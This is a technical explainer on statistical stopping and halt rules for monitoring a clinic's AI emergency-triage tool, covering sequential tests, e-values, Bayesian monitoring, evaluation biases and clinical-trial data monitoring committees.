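Suppose the clinic plans for 200 emergencies, accepts a 5% risk of a false stop and chooses the Pocock type. At the first look, after 40 emergencies, t is 0.2 and the function allows 1.5 of the 5 percentage points. Halting at six misses uses 1.4 points. When the complaint arrives after 70 emergencies, t is 0.35 and the function allows 2.4 points in total, which leaves 1.0 for this look. A tool exactly at the limit has a 1.6% chance of passing the first look and then having eight or more misses by the second, which exceeds the 1.0 points available. The chance for nine or more is 0.4%, so the clinic halts the tool at nine. The remaining 0.6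 points can be used at later looks.

A team could abuse this freedom by checking more often when the count approaches the boundary. According to DeMets and Lan, more than doubling the frequency of checks in response to a strong trend has very little effect on the total risk if the spending function is smooth. They also cite a worst-case calculation in which someone deliberately exploiting a spending function could double the risk. With the functions in common use, though, even deliberate timing raised the risk no more than accidental timing reasonably could.

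Alpha spending still needs a planned total number of emergencies, because t is a fraction of that total, and a tool in daily use has no such limit. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) handles tests without a planned end by spending alpha in a geometric series. The clinic could spend 2.5 points in the first year, 1.25 in the second, 0.625 in the third, and keep halving the amount each year. The total would never exceed five points, but a halt would require stronger evidence each year, which is undesirable in a safety rule.

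New versions of the tool create the same problem for Rule B. If the developer submits ten versions at the limit, each with a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) sets one limit on the risk of ever deploying a bad version and spreads it over all future updates. The paper covers AI systems that make statistical decisions, such as whether two medicines are equivalent. An update passes only if the exact upper bound on its false positive rate, calculated from simulated studies, is low enough in every scenario. For a target of 5% and a lifetime risk of 0.5%, the bound must be 4.52% or lower.

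### Wald's running score

In the 1940s, the mathematician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which allows the data to be checked after every case. It measures how much better one miss rate explains the results so far than another. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, manufacturers used the test for quality control during the Second World War.

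The clinic has to name a good rate and a bad rate, say 5% and 10%, and two tolerated risks, say 5% for a false stop and 10% for a missed stop. A miss is twice as likely at the bad rate, so each miss adds ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05), or 0.693, to a running score. A catch is slightly less likely at the bad rate, so each one subtracts ln(0.95 ÷ 0.90), or 0.054. The score starts at zero, and there are two boundaries:

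halt at ln((1 − 0.10) ÷ 0.05) = 2.89

clear the tool at ln(0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.05)) = −2.25

Four misses add up to only 2.77, which is below the 2.89 needed to halt the tool. Five add up to 3.47, and the score stays above 2.89 with up to ten catches. The tool therefore halts if it makes five misses within the first 15 emergencies. The same calculation gives limits of six misses within 29 emergencies, seven within 43 and eight within 57, and a nurse could keep all four limits on a card.

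The tool reaches the lower boundary and is cleared after 42 emergencies without a miss. But Yao, Zhu and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, note that people who monitor harm can usually ignore this boundary, since they have no reason to stop watching a treatment that seems safe. Without the lower boundary, by Wald's approximation, a tool that misses 10% of emergencies is halted after an average of about 140 emergencies, and one that misses 20% after about 30, or eight weeks. A single test with the same two risks would need well over 200 emergencies.

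The choice of bad rate strongly affects when a tool is halted. Yao and colleagues work through a hypothetical trial in which an adverse event rate of 5% is acceptable and 21% is not. Three events among the first 11 patients are enough to call an emergency meeting. If the clinic chose 20% as its bad rate, three misses in ten would halt the tool. But a tool that missed 10% would lower the score on average and might never be halted, because its results would, on average, fit the good rate better than the bad one.

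The method is weaker for tools whose true miss rate lies between the two rates. With both boundaries in place, the test still always ends, and in the clinic's slowest case (a tool that misses about 7%) it takes about 175 emergencies on average. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* therefore overstates the problem when it suggests that the test never caught on in medicine because it may never reach a decision when the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. The criticism is fairer if the clinic drops the lower boundary, because a tool that misses 6%, which is over the limit, then has only about a one in five chance of ever being halted.

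The score also reacts too slowly when a tool already in use gets worse, because earlier good results still count. After a year with four misses in 200 emergencies, the score is about −7.8. If an update then raises the miss rate to 20%, the score takes about 110 emergencies to reach the boundary, instead of the 30 it would take from zero. Engineers avoid this with a CUSUM chart, which resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative. With these resets, however, even a good tool will eventually cross the boundary, so the developer has to promise a long average time between false alarms instead of a small chance of ever having one. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), on monitoring models that predict loan defaults, gives a guarantee of this type. With monthly checks and an error level of 5%, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months.

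### E-values and confidence sequences

Without the lower boundary, Wald's test guarantees only that a tool at the limit has at most a 1 in 18 chance of ever being halted, because a score of 2.89 means that the data are 18 times as likely at the bad rate as at the limit. To lower that maximum chance to 1 in 20, the clinic halts the tool when this ratio reaches 20. Five misses then trigger a halt only if they occur within 13 emergencies instead of 15, and eight only if they occur within 55 instead of 57.

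The reason this works is easiest to see as a bet. Someone starts with one pound and bets against the tool. A miss doubles the money, and a catch multiplies it by 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or 0.947. If the true miss rate is exactly 5%, the average result of a round is

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1

so the game is fair, and if the tool misses less than 5%, the bettor loses on average. Now imagine many bettors who stop as soon as they have 20 pounds. If more than one in 20 got there, their average would be above one pound, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone looks.

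Statisticians call the bettor's money an e-value, and the running series of such values an e-process. The result about the chance of reaching 20 is called Ville's inequality. In general, the clinic halts when the e-process reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated risk of a false stop. As *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains, e-values generalise likelihood ratios such as Wald's, so a developer can also build them for data with no simple probability model. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies the same boundary to AI agents and lets an operator check it after every tool call or every batch of runs.

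A confidence sequence is the matching form of interval. The clinic computes a new one after each emergency, and there is a 95% chance that every interval in the whole series contains the true rate. One simple version keeps every rate p for which the chance of exactly the observed number of misses in n emergencies is above

1 ÷ (20 × (n + 1))

With three misses in 50 emergencies, the confidence sequence gives a range of 0.4% to 23%, while the Wilson interval is 2.1% to 16.2%. With 12 misses in 200, the confidence sequence gives 1.8% to 13.7% and the Wilson interval is 3.5% to 10.2%. The confidence sequence is about 60% wider in the first case and 75% wider in the second, and matching the Wilson interval's width takes around three times as many emergencies.

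Here is what that means for a halt:

| Method | Misses that halt the tool at 50 emergencies | At 200 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A, one look only | 6 | 17 |
| E-value aimed at a 10% miss rate | 8 | 19 |
| Confidence sequence | 9 | 23 |

The e-value needs less data because the clinic has specified in advance the error rate it fears. The confidence sequence has to allow for every possible rate, but it gives an estimate that the clinic can quote on any day. It can also be used to compare current performance with past performance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an alarm, proposed by Podkopaev and Ramdas in 2022, that fires when the confidence sequence's lower bound on a model's current error rate exceeds an upper bound on its original rate plus a chosen tolerance.

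If the clinic updates the tool's score after every emergency, it has to finish reviewing a day's messages before counting that day. The nurse finds out within minutes when the tool catches an emergency, but a miss may be found only when a physician reviews the unflagged messages. Adding results as they arrive would therefore make the score look too good.

### Bayesian monitoring

A Bayesian rule halts the tool when the probability that its true miss rate exceeds the limit passes a set value. Thall (2025), in *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials*, says that the cutoff is usually between 0.80 and 0.95. The calculation starts from a prior, as the Jeffreys interval does, and Thall advises one that carries no more weight than one or two patients. For the clinic, this could be a beta distribution with parameters 0.05 and 0.95, which has a mean of 5% and the weight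 of a single emergency. After x misses in n emergencies, the updated distribution is

beta(0.05 + x, 0.95 + n − x)

and a spreadsheet gives the share of it above 5%.

Trial designers usually translate the rule into counts. *PIONEER-Panc*, a trial platform for pancreatic cancer, proposes stopping a treatment if there is more than an 80% probability that over 30% of patients suffer serious side effects, which means 5 patients in 10, 8 in 20 or 12 in 30. A more cautious protocol, *A safety study of intraoperative radiation therapy following stereotactic body radiation therapy*, suspends recruitment once there is a 70% probability that the complication rate is above 40%. This rule applies from the third patient, so two complications among the first three are enough to suspend recruitment.

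Many Bayesians see no need to correct for repeated looks at the data. If the prior is right, at least 95% of the tools halted at a 95% probability of being over the limit really are over it, however often the clinic looked. But this is an average over all the tools that the prior describes. A developer whose tool is at the limit can't use it to work out the chance of a halt, which still rises with more looks.

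Designers therefore calibrate the cutoff by simulation. They assume a true rate of 5%, generate 10,000 simulated years of 200 emergencies each, apply the rule at every look and count the years that end in a halt. They then repeat this for other true rates. Thall gives an example with an acceptable rate of 20%, an unacceptable rate of 40%, a cutoff of 0.90 and looks after eight and 16 of 24 patients. The rule stops the treatment if there are four events in the first eight patients or six in the first 16. In simulations, it stopped 10% of trials at the acceptable rate and 70% at the unacceptable rate.

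The clinic's case is small enough to calculate exactly. With the prior above, five looks and a cutoff of 0.95, the rule halts the tool at 5, 8, 11, 14 or 16 misses at successive looks, almost the same counts as the uncorrected Rule A. A tool with a true rate of 5% then has an 11% chance of being halted within the year. Raising the cutoff to 0.98 gives exactly the Pocock counts in the earlier table and lowers that chance to 4%. On data this simple, calibrating the rule matters more than choosing between Bayesian and traditional methods.

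The prior gives the developer another way to influence the rule. Suppose the developer is confident that the tool misses 2% of emergencies and gives that belief the weight of 100 emergencies. Six misses in the first 40 would then leave only about a 60% probability that the tool is over the limit, and it would keep running. Someone other than the developer should approve both the prior and the limit.

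### Stopping rules in AI testing

Recent AI work uses early stopping for purposes other than preventing harm, and the rules don't automatically transfer from one purpose to another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a free tool called optstop. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), so unnecessary runs are expensive. The tool stops sampling when the Bayesian interval around a model's score is narrow enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without changing the estimated scores. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), defines the main criterion as an interval width below a threshold the user chooses.

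Such a rule would end the clinic's test once the miss rate was measured precisely enough, whether that rate was 30% or 1%, so somebody would still have to compare the result with the limit.

Stopping when an estimate is precise enough can also mislead when errors are rare, because the interval is narrowest when there are none. If the clinic stopped testing once the Wilson interval was less than 7.5 points wide, a tool without a miss would finish after 48 emergencies, while a single miss would prolong the test. A tool with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 9% chance of getting through those 48 emergencies without a miss. AISI guards against the equivalent problem in its own work, where a rare success may reveal a dangerous ability. Its tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

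*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies a problem much closer to a halt rule. An AI system writes a program, a checker scores it, and the system revises it until the score seems good enough to release. If the system can't solve the task, each round is another chance for a wrong program to pass the check. If that chance is at least 1% in every round, regardless of earlier rounds, the probability of a false release within 100 rounds is at least 63%.

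To prevent this, Cho and Sun collect earlier failures that scored unusually well. They rank each new score against this pool, convert the rank into evidence, and release the program only when the e-process reaches 1/α. As under Rule B, the burden of proof is on the system. On a set of programming tasks, their method released fewer wrong programs too early than simpler stopping rules did, and it still released programs for many of the tasks that the system eventually solved.

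The guarantee limits how often the system releases an answer to a task it can't reliably solve. It doesn't limit the share of released programs that are wrong. It also holds only if the stored failures are at least as deceptive as new ones, so a developer who changes the system, the checker or the kind of task has to rebuild the pool.

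## Errors that the confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which emergencies end up in the sample. It doesn't widen if the cases are related to each other, wrongly graded or unlike the messages the tool will handle. Collecting more cases can make the result more misleading, because the interval narrows around the wrong number.

### Emergencies that resemble each other

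Suppose the developer collects the 50 emergencies from ten clinics, five from each. At one clinic, patients write through an app that cuts messages off at 200 characters, and the tool handles short messages badly. Misses there tend to cluster, so the clinic's five messages give the developer less information than five messages from five different clinics would.

To work out how much less, count each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. If the true miss rate is p, each result has a variance of p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between two results from the same clinic, and assume that results from different clinics are unrelated. The variance of the total number of misses is the sum of the n separate variances, plus a covariance of ρ × p(1 − p) for each result paired with each other result from its clinic. With m emergencies per clinic, every result has m − 1 partners, so

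variance of the total = n × p(1 − p) + n × (m − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p)

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the miss rate:

p(1 − p) ÷ n × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The last factor is the design effect. A smaller number of independent emergencies would give the same variance, and that number is the effective sample size:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With five emergencies per clinic and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 50 ÷ 1.8, or about 28. The table gives the Wilson interval for three misses in 50, recalculated with the effective sample size.

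| Correlation within a clinic | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2.1% to 16.2% |
| 0.059 | 40 | 1.8% to 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 1.5% to 21.2% |
| 0.451 | 18 | 1.1% to 26.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7% to 35.7% |

Two of these correlations come from real patients. Knox and Chondros (2004), in *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, used records of 100 consecutive patient encounters from each of 1,047 Australian general practitioners. The correlation within a doctor's encounters ranged from 0.005 for eye problems to 0.059 for psychological problems across the types of health problem, and was 0.451 for the language patients spoke at home. These figures are only a rough guide because they describe patients, not software errors. But a tool that fails mainly on Spanish messages will have more misses in clinics with many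 Spanish speakers.

Clustering makes both kinds of wrong decision more common. The first test in the specimen rule allows two misses in 50. If clinics' miss rates vary enough to give a correlation of 0.2, the test passes a tool with an average miss rate of 10% about 20% of the time instead of 11%. The test fails a tool with an average miss rate of 2% about 13% of the time instead of 8%.

The error is much larger when each source supplies many cases. Kalanxhi, Osena and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval methods for antimicrobial resistance surveillance data*, repeatedly drew ten laboratories at random from a US database and estimated how often staphylococcus bacteria resisted each of three antibiotics. Some of these laboratories had contributed thousands of samples. The 95% Wilson interval contained the database's overall rate only 55%, 16% and 21% of the time. Drawing 25 or 50 laboratories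 did not significantly improve these results, but intervals that allowed for the clustering of samples by laboratory did far better. For one antibiotic, with about 148,000 samples from 174 laboratories, allowing for clustering made the interval 11 times as wide, which is roughly the width that 1,200 independent samples would give.

Analysts can also estimate the effect of clustering from the results themselves. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a clustered standard error, which in the clinic example means adding up each clinic's deviations from the overall miss rate before squaring the totals. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this method tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score. On another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

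With three misses in 50, however, the estimate is based on very little data. The clustered standard error is 2.9 percentage points if the misses come from three different clinics and 5.7 if they all come from one. If there are no misses it is zero, the same fault that made the Wald interval unusable. A developer with a small test set should therefore assume a correlation in advance and write it into the rule. Taking fewer cases from each clinic and including more clinics also helps, since *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* shows that smaller clusters reduce the design effect. Two emergencies from each of 25 clinics would give about as much information as 42 independent ones, again with a correlation of 0.2.

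If the clinic tests the tool only on its own messages and will use it nowhere else, differences between clinics don't matter. The clinic still has to watch for a patient who sends four messages about the same chest pain. The simplest solution is to count only the first message.

### Repeated runs and the wider population

Many AI tools sometimes answer the same input differently. A developer with few emergency messages to test might therefore run the 50 messages ten times each and report 30 misses in 500. The Wilson interval would then be 4.2% to 8.4%, about a third as wide as before. But if the tool missed the same three messages every time, the repeats added no information about its miss rate. The ten runs of each message would be perfectly correlated, and the formula above, with messages in place of clinics, would give an effective sample size of 50.

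If the answers do vary, repeating the runs reduces the uncertainty that comes from the tool's inconsistency, but not the uncertainty that comes from having only 50 messages. Miller gives an example in which questions range evenly from never answered correctly to always answered correctly. Answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and answering it four times cuts the variance by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises averaging the scores for each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

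Repeated runs also show whether a system fails on the same tasks each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on five runs of each task, points out that two systems with the same accuracy can differ in this way. If a system always fails on the same tasks, people can find the pattern and work around it. Failures that occur on different tasks each time are much harder to guard against. The clinic could route a known type of missed message straight to a nurse, but it can't do that if the misses are random.

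The halt rule has to fix the number of runs, or the developer can report the best run. Suppose ten of the 50 messages are borderline, and the tool misses each of them in 30% of runs but always catches the other 40. It averages three misses per run, one more than the first test allows, but still has a 38% chance of passing on a single run. If the developer can run the test five times and report the best result, the chance of passing rises to 91%. If the clinic will process each message once, the halt rule should use the result of the first run.

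An accuracy figure can describe only these 50 messages or the wider population of similar messages. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the message reader always gives the same answer to the same message, three misses in 50 make its benchmark miss rate 6%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized miss rate, which is the one that matters to the next patient, could still be 2% or 16%.

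Keller and colleagues compared ways of estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, using 22 leading language models and three public benchmarks. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the study, this method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark questions, but the evidence was too weak to show a difference on the wider population of questions. A developer can therefore correctly report that a new version beat the old one on the test without knowing whether it will do better in the clinic.

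The study also used generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data. They also showed where the variation came from. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy questions, the models' answers to any one table question were more consistent from run to run, but their performance varied more between questions. This approach suits a laboratory with 22 models and hundreds of questions, but a clinic with one tool and three misses has too little data for it to add much.

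Generalized accuracy still covers only questions like those in the test. If all 50 messages are in English, no statistical model can make up for the lack of Spanish ones.

### Faulty grading

With so few emergencies, one wrong label can decide the result. If the physicians mark a harmless message as an emergency and the tool correctly leaves it alone, the test counts a miss. For a tool that misses 2% of real emergencies, that one labeling error raises the chance of failing the first test from 8% to 26%. The Princeton researchers found a similar problem in a customer service benchmark, where wrong answer keys made AI agents look overconfident on tasks they had solved. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, the agents' ability to predict their own failures appeared to improve in almost every case.

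The specimen rule already assigns the grading to two physicians. It can also require that they grade independently and that a third physician settle any disagreements before anyone counts the misses.

Physicians are expensive, so a developer may want software to do the grading. Suppose a later version of the tool writes the nurse a short note instead of raising a flag. Somebody has to judge whether each note made the emergency clear, and the developer gives this job to a second language model. This automated grader can make two mistakes. It can accept a note that hid the emergency, or reject one that was fine. The reported miss rate is

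true rate × (1 − share of misses accepted) + (1 − true rate) × share of good notes rejected

Suppose the true miss rate is 8%, and the grader accepts half of the bad notes and rejects 1% of the good ones. The measured miss rate is then 4% + 0.92%, or about 4.9%, just within the limit. On 1,000 emergencies from many clinics, the Wilson interval around that figure is 3.7% to 6.4%, which excludes the true rate. Yet the grader agrees with the physicians on 95% of the notes, because misses are rare and nearly all of the agreement is on notes that were obviously fine.

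Prediction-powered inference corrects such a bias with a small set of human labels. The physicians grade a random sample of, say, 100 of the 1,000 notes and find eight misses. On the same 100, the grader reports five. It has understated the miss rate by three percentage points, so the corrected estimate is

4.9% + (8% − 5%) = 7.9%

The interval has to include the uncertainty in both parts. The variance of the disagreements, divided by 100, is about ten times as large as the variance of the grader's results, divided by 1,000. The combined interval is roughly 3.4% to 12.4%, which is wider than the grader's own interval but contains the true rate. Refined versions of the method give the grader less weight when its scores correlate less with the physicians' scores.

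The grader's contribution is to make the human labels go further. Arawjo, whose evalstats package supplied the earlier comparison of intervals, gives a formula for the effective number of human labels. If N is the total number of cases and r is the correlation between the human and automated scores, it is

human labels ÷ (1 − r² × (1 − human labels ÷ N))

In the example r² is about 0.38, so the physicians' 100 labels give about the same precision as 150 would without the grader. Arawjo considers a grader worthwhile if r² is at least 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2.

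He also simulated experiments in which two or more groups had equal true scores, and counted how often a standard test on the uncorrected automated scores found a difference. More surprisingly, on scores from 1 to 5, these false findings were most common when the grader's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". They became acceptably rare only above 0.99. This is probably because a bias towards one group is hard to distinguish from noise when the grader is erratic, but becomes statistically significant as the noise falls. For pass-or-fail grades, which halt rules use, closer agreement made false findings less common. But even an agreement of 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts chance agreement, left a false finding rate of about 37% in one case.

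Arawjo also demonstrates the problem on real essays. Six language models graded 860 essays by US students learning English, on four topics, and he averaged their scores. Agreement with trained human raters was "substantial" by the usual standard. The automated scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the full set of human scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had mostly overrated essays on one topic. Correcting the scores with 30 human-graded essays per topic removed the difference. Across 300 random selections of those essays, the corrected analysis produced a reportable false finding 3.7% of the time.

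Using only the 30 human grades per topic gave the same 3.7%. So the correction made the automated grader safe to use, but the result was no safer than using human grades alone. A corrected grader is useful when there are far more cases than people can grade. The physicians should grade all of the clinic's first 50 emergencies.

Adding more test cases doesn't remove a grader's bias towards a particular system. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates the sources of variation in automated scores and concludes that only adding more graders reduces this bias. In the essay example, averaging the scores of six models from six companies still left a bias large enough to produce a false result, which suggests a limit to that advice.

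The correction is less reliable when misses are rare. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels. The grader in the clinic's example disagrees with the physicians on about 5% of notes, so it has a 22% chance of agreeing with them on all 30. The correction would then be zero, and the developer would report 4.9% with unjustified confidence. Arawjo acknowledges this problem and suggests adding a few artificial disagreements to the labelled set. For a halt rule, it seems better to require enough human labels to include several real misses. The developer must also choose the labelled notes at random and must not have used them to adjust the grader, or the correction will understate the grader's errors.

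### A test set the developer has already used

After a failed test, a sensible developer studies the three missed messages and improves the tool. One message was "my chest feels tight", so the new version recognises tightness. Retested on the same 50 emergencies, the tool misses none, and the confidence interval for its miss rate is 0% to 7.1%. But the retest shows only that the tool now catches the three messages the developer studied. Its miss rate on new emergencies may have hardly changed.

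Reusing test messages skews the results even if nobody reads the messages. A developer who tries ten versions on the same 50 messages and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck. If every version misses 10% of emergencies and their errors are unrelated, there is a 69% chance that at least one passes the first test. Real versions share many errors, so the actual chance would be lower. A language model's training data may also include the test messages, especially if the developer took them from a public collection.

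Reuse of test cases shows up as a gap between the old score and the score on fresh cases, so the developer can detect it only by collecting new ones. The specimen rule therefore requires new emergencies after every halt and for every new version. Somebody also has to make sure that the developer hasn't seen the new cases.

NIST began a programme for this purpose, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. According to NIST (2026), data providers submit a task with original datasets that others can't access. Model providers submit their models, and NIST runs the tests itself and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Participation is voluntary. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks. In its *FAQs*, NIST says the first tasks concern quantum dots, genomic data and events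 in videos, and cautions that a model shouldn't be expected to perform similarly on new data and tasks.

A clinic can make the same arrangement on a small scale. The medical director keeps the messages, and the developer hands over the tool and learns only the number of misses. This prevents the tool from learning the messages, but the developer can still select among versions. If the developer can submit ten versions, the 69% still applies, so the rule should allow only one submission for each set of messages.

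### Patients and messages the test set lacked

The way the clinic finds its 50 emergencies affects how hard they are for the tool to recognize. Only 2% of messages describe an emergency, so physicians would have to read about 2,500 messages to find 50. Pulling the messages of patients who went to hospital by ambulance would be much quicker. But those patients may have described their symptoms more clearly than emergency patients who stayed at home, which would make the tool look better than it is. The rule can avoid this by requiring the test to include every emergency among the messages received between two dates.

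A model can perform much worse on new patients than on the data used to develop it. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, built a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It developed and validated the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, so any confidence interval around its results would have been tiny. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan figure was 0.63, with a confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64.

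At the alert cut-off that Wong and colleagues examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis. The result comes from one hospital system and doesn't show that the model had deteriorated over time. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis, in which case the problem is grading as well as unfamiliar patients.

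Epic has since changed the model. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in October 2022 that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Such an order often means a doctor already suspects an infection, so an alert based on it may come too late to help. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. This should reduce the mismatch, but each hospital then has a different model, so a test at one hospital doesn't show how well another hospital's model works.

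A tool's miss rate can also rise in the clinic that tested it, even if the software doesn't change. Suppose the message reader misses 2% of clearly worded emergencies and 20% of vague ones. If a tenth of emergencies are vague, its overall miss rate is 3.8%. The clinic then takes on a care home whose staff write in abbreviations, which raises the vague share to 30% and the miss rate to 7.4%. With 200 emergencies a year, the clinic may need many months to detect this from the misses alone.

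The change in the messages themselves is visible much sooner, because the clinic receives about 190 a week. The clinic can track their length, language and origin, and the rule can return the tool to restricted use when one of these moves outside a range fixed in advance. Not every such change will raise the miss rate, so it should prompt a new test before a full halt. An unannounced update by the company that supplies the underlying language model needs the same response, since the clinic is then using a version nobody there has tested. Regulators require this kind of monitoring for some medical devices. Physicians still have to read a random sample of unflagged messages, because a tool can start missing emergencies even when the messages look the same.

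## How clinical trials write and apply stopping rules

The clinic's medical director now has many jobs, including keeping the test messages, applying the counts, halting the tool and deciding on overrides. A large clinical trial divides this work among several groups, and the people with the most to gain from good results don't see them until the end.

The sponsor, often a drug company or a university, runs the trial and makes the final decisions. An outside data monitoring committee reviews the results as they accumulate and recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. According to FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft replacement for its 2006 guidance, some trials have had such committees since the early 1960s, and drug companies began to use them more in the 1990s. US rules require one only for certain emergency research conducted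 without every patient's consent, but FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients are at risk of death or serious illness. A short trial that recruits quickly may be over by the time a committee meets.

### The protocol and the charter

The sponsor writes the stopping rule into the protocol, the trial's master plan, before the first patient joins. A second document, the charter, sets when the committee meets, which results it receives, who prepares them, who may attend and which recommendations it can make. FDA wants every member to agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the trial starts. The charter should also bar the committee from redesigning the trial once it has seen results by treatment group, because its members could otherwise switch to whichever outcome or subgroup happened to look best.

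Apart from their fee, committee members should have no ongoing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. People known to hold strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too. A medical director who has told colleagues that the message reader will save the clinic would fail this test, even without a financial tie. The sponsor or the trial's leadership generally appoints the committee, which weakens its independence.

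A separate group of adjudicators, who don't know which treatment each patient received, decides which events count, such as whether a borderline case was really a heart attack. FDA says the monitoring committee shouldn't also make these judgments, because it knows how each treatment is doing. Likewise, under the clinic's specimen rule, the two physicians who label the emergencies can't see the tool's output.

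### Results that the sponsor does not see

A statistician with no other role in the trial prepares the interim results, and the data monitoring committee discusses them in a closed session. FDA wants these results to cover benefits as well as harms. The sponsor may attend an open session on matters such as recruitment and dropouts. After most meetings, the sponsor learns only that the committee recommends continuing the trial as planned.

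FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an international guideline on trials that plan in advance how to respond to interim results, explains the reasons for this secrecy. Regulators and drug companies agreed the text for consultation in June 2025, and FDA published it that September as a draft, "not for implementation". Doctors who hear of a disappointing early estimate may take it as proof that the treatment fails. They may then enrol fewer patients, and some patients may drop out, making the final result hard to interpret. People can also infer interim results from the committee's decisions. If the committee sets a new sample size by a formula based on the interim effect, anyone who knows the formula can calculate the effect from the new size.

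Results also keep arriving while the statistician checks the data for an interim analysis. If the committee then stops the trial, FDA expects the sponsor to report both the interim analysis and a later analysis of all the data. Similarly, when the clinic's tool reaches its sixth miss in 40 emergencies, physicians may still have a week of unflagged messages to read. The clinic should still halt the tool, but the director should also publish the later count that includes those messages.

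### From results to a recommendation

A committee usually needs less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. The FDA endorses this approach but allows an exception when a treatment seems to be working and a possible side effect appears. It may then be worth measuring the side effect precisely before deciding whether to stop, because a false alarm could deprive patients of a good treatment.

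The committee can also recommend measures milder than stopping, such as excluding the patients at greatest risk, lowering the dose, warning participants, or suspending enrolment until a particular doubt is resolved. For the message reader, the equivalents would be to exclude Spanish messages, lower its cut-off, tell patients to phone if they are worried, or add no new clinics.

The committee sends the sponsor its recommendation with only the data the sponsor needs to make a reasonable decision. The sponsor can refuse the recommendation, but it is hard to do so in private. Sponsors or investigators must report significant new information to the ethics boards that oversee the participating hospitals, and FDA gives a committee's recommendation as an example of such information. An ethics board must then consider whether the trial is still acceptable at its sites. An AI developer that sets up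 an advisory committee can ignore its advice in private unless the developer also gives someone outside the company a right to hear that advice.

### Rules for harm in three protocols

Published protocols vary a great deal in how they treat harm. Drennan, Dorian and colleagues (2020), in *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, set a numerical limit. Their trial concerns people in Ontario whose hearts are still in a chaotic rhythm after three electric shocks. Paramedics continue with standard shocks, move the pads to a different position, or use two defibrillators in rapid succession. The monitoring board has three members, a biostatistician and two clinical experts. After 450 of a planned 930 patients, it makes one comparison and treats a one-sided p-value below 0.0005 as grounds to stop for harm. (The p-value is the chance of a difference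 at least this bad if the treatments were really equal.)

This is a Haybittle-Peto limit, the very strict kind, and crossing it takes many deaths. The investigators assumed that 12% of patients would survive with standard shocks, or 18 in a group of 150. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, the rule would stop the trial only if about three or fewer patients in the other group survived. If nine survived, half as many as with standard shocks, the p-value would be about 0.035 and the trial could continue.

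That is far more proof than FDA's advice suggests. The board has other chances to object, since it meets every year and considers adverse events. The limit therefore seems to mark the point where continuing would be indefensible, well after the board would have started to worry. Even then, the principal investigator, who leads the trial, has the final authority to stop it.

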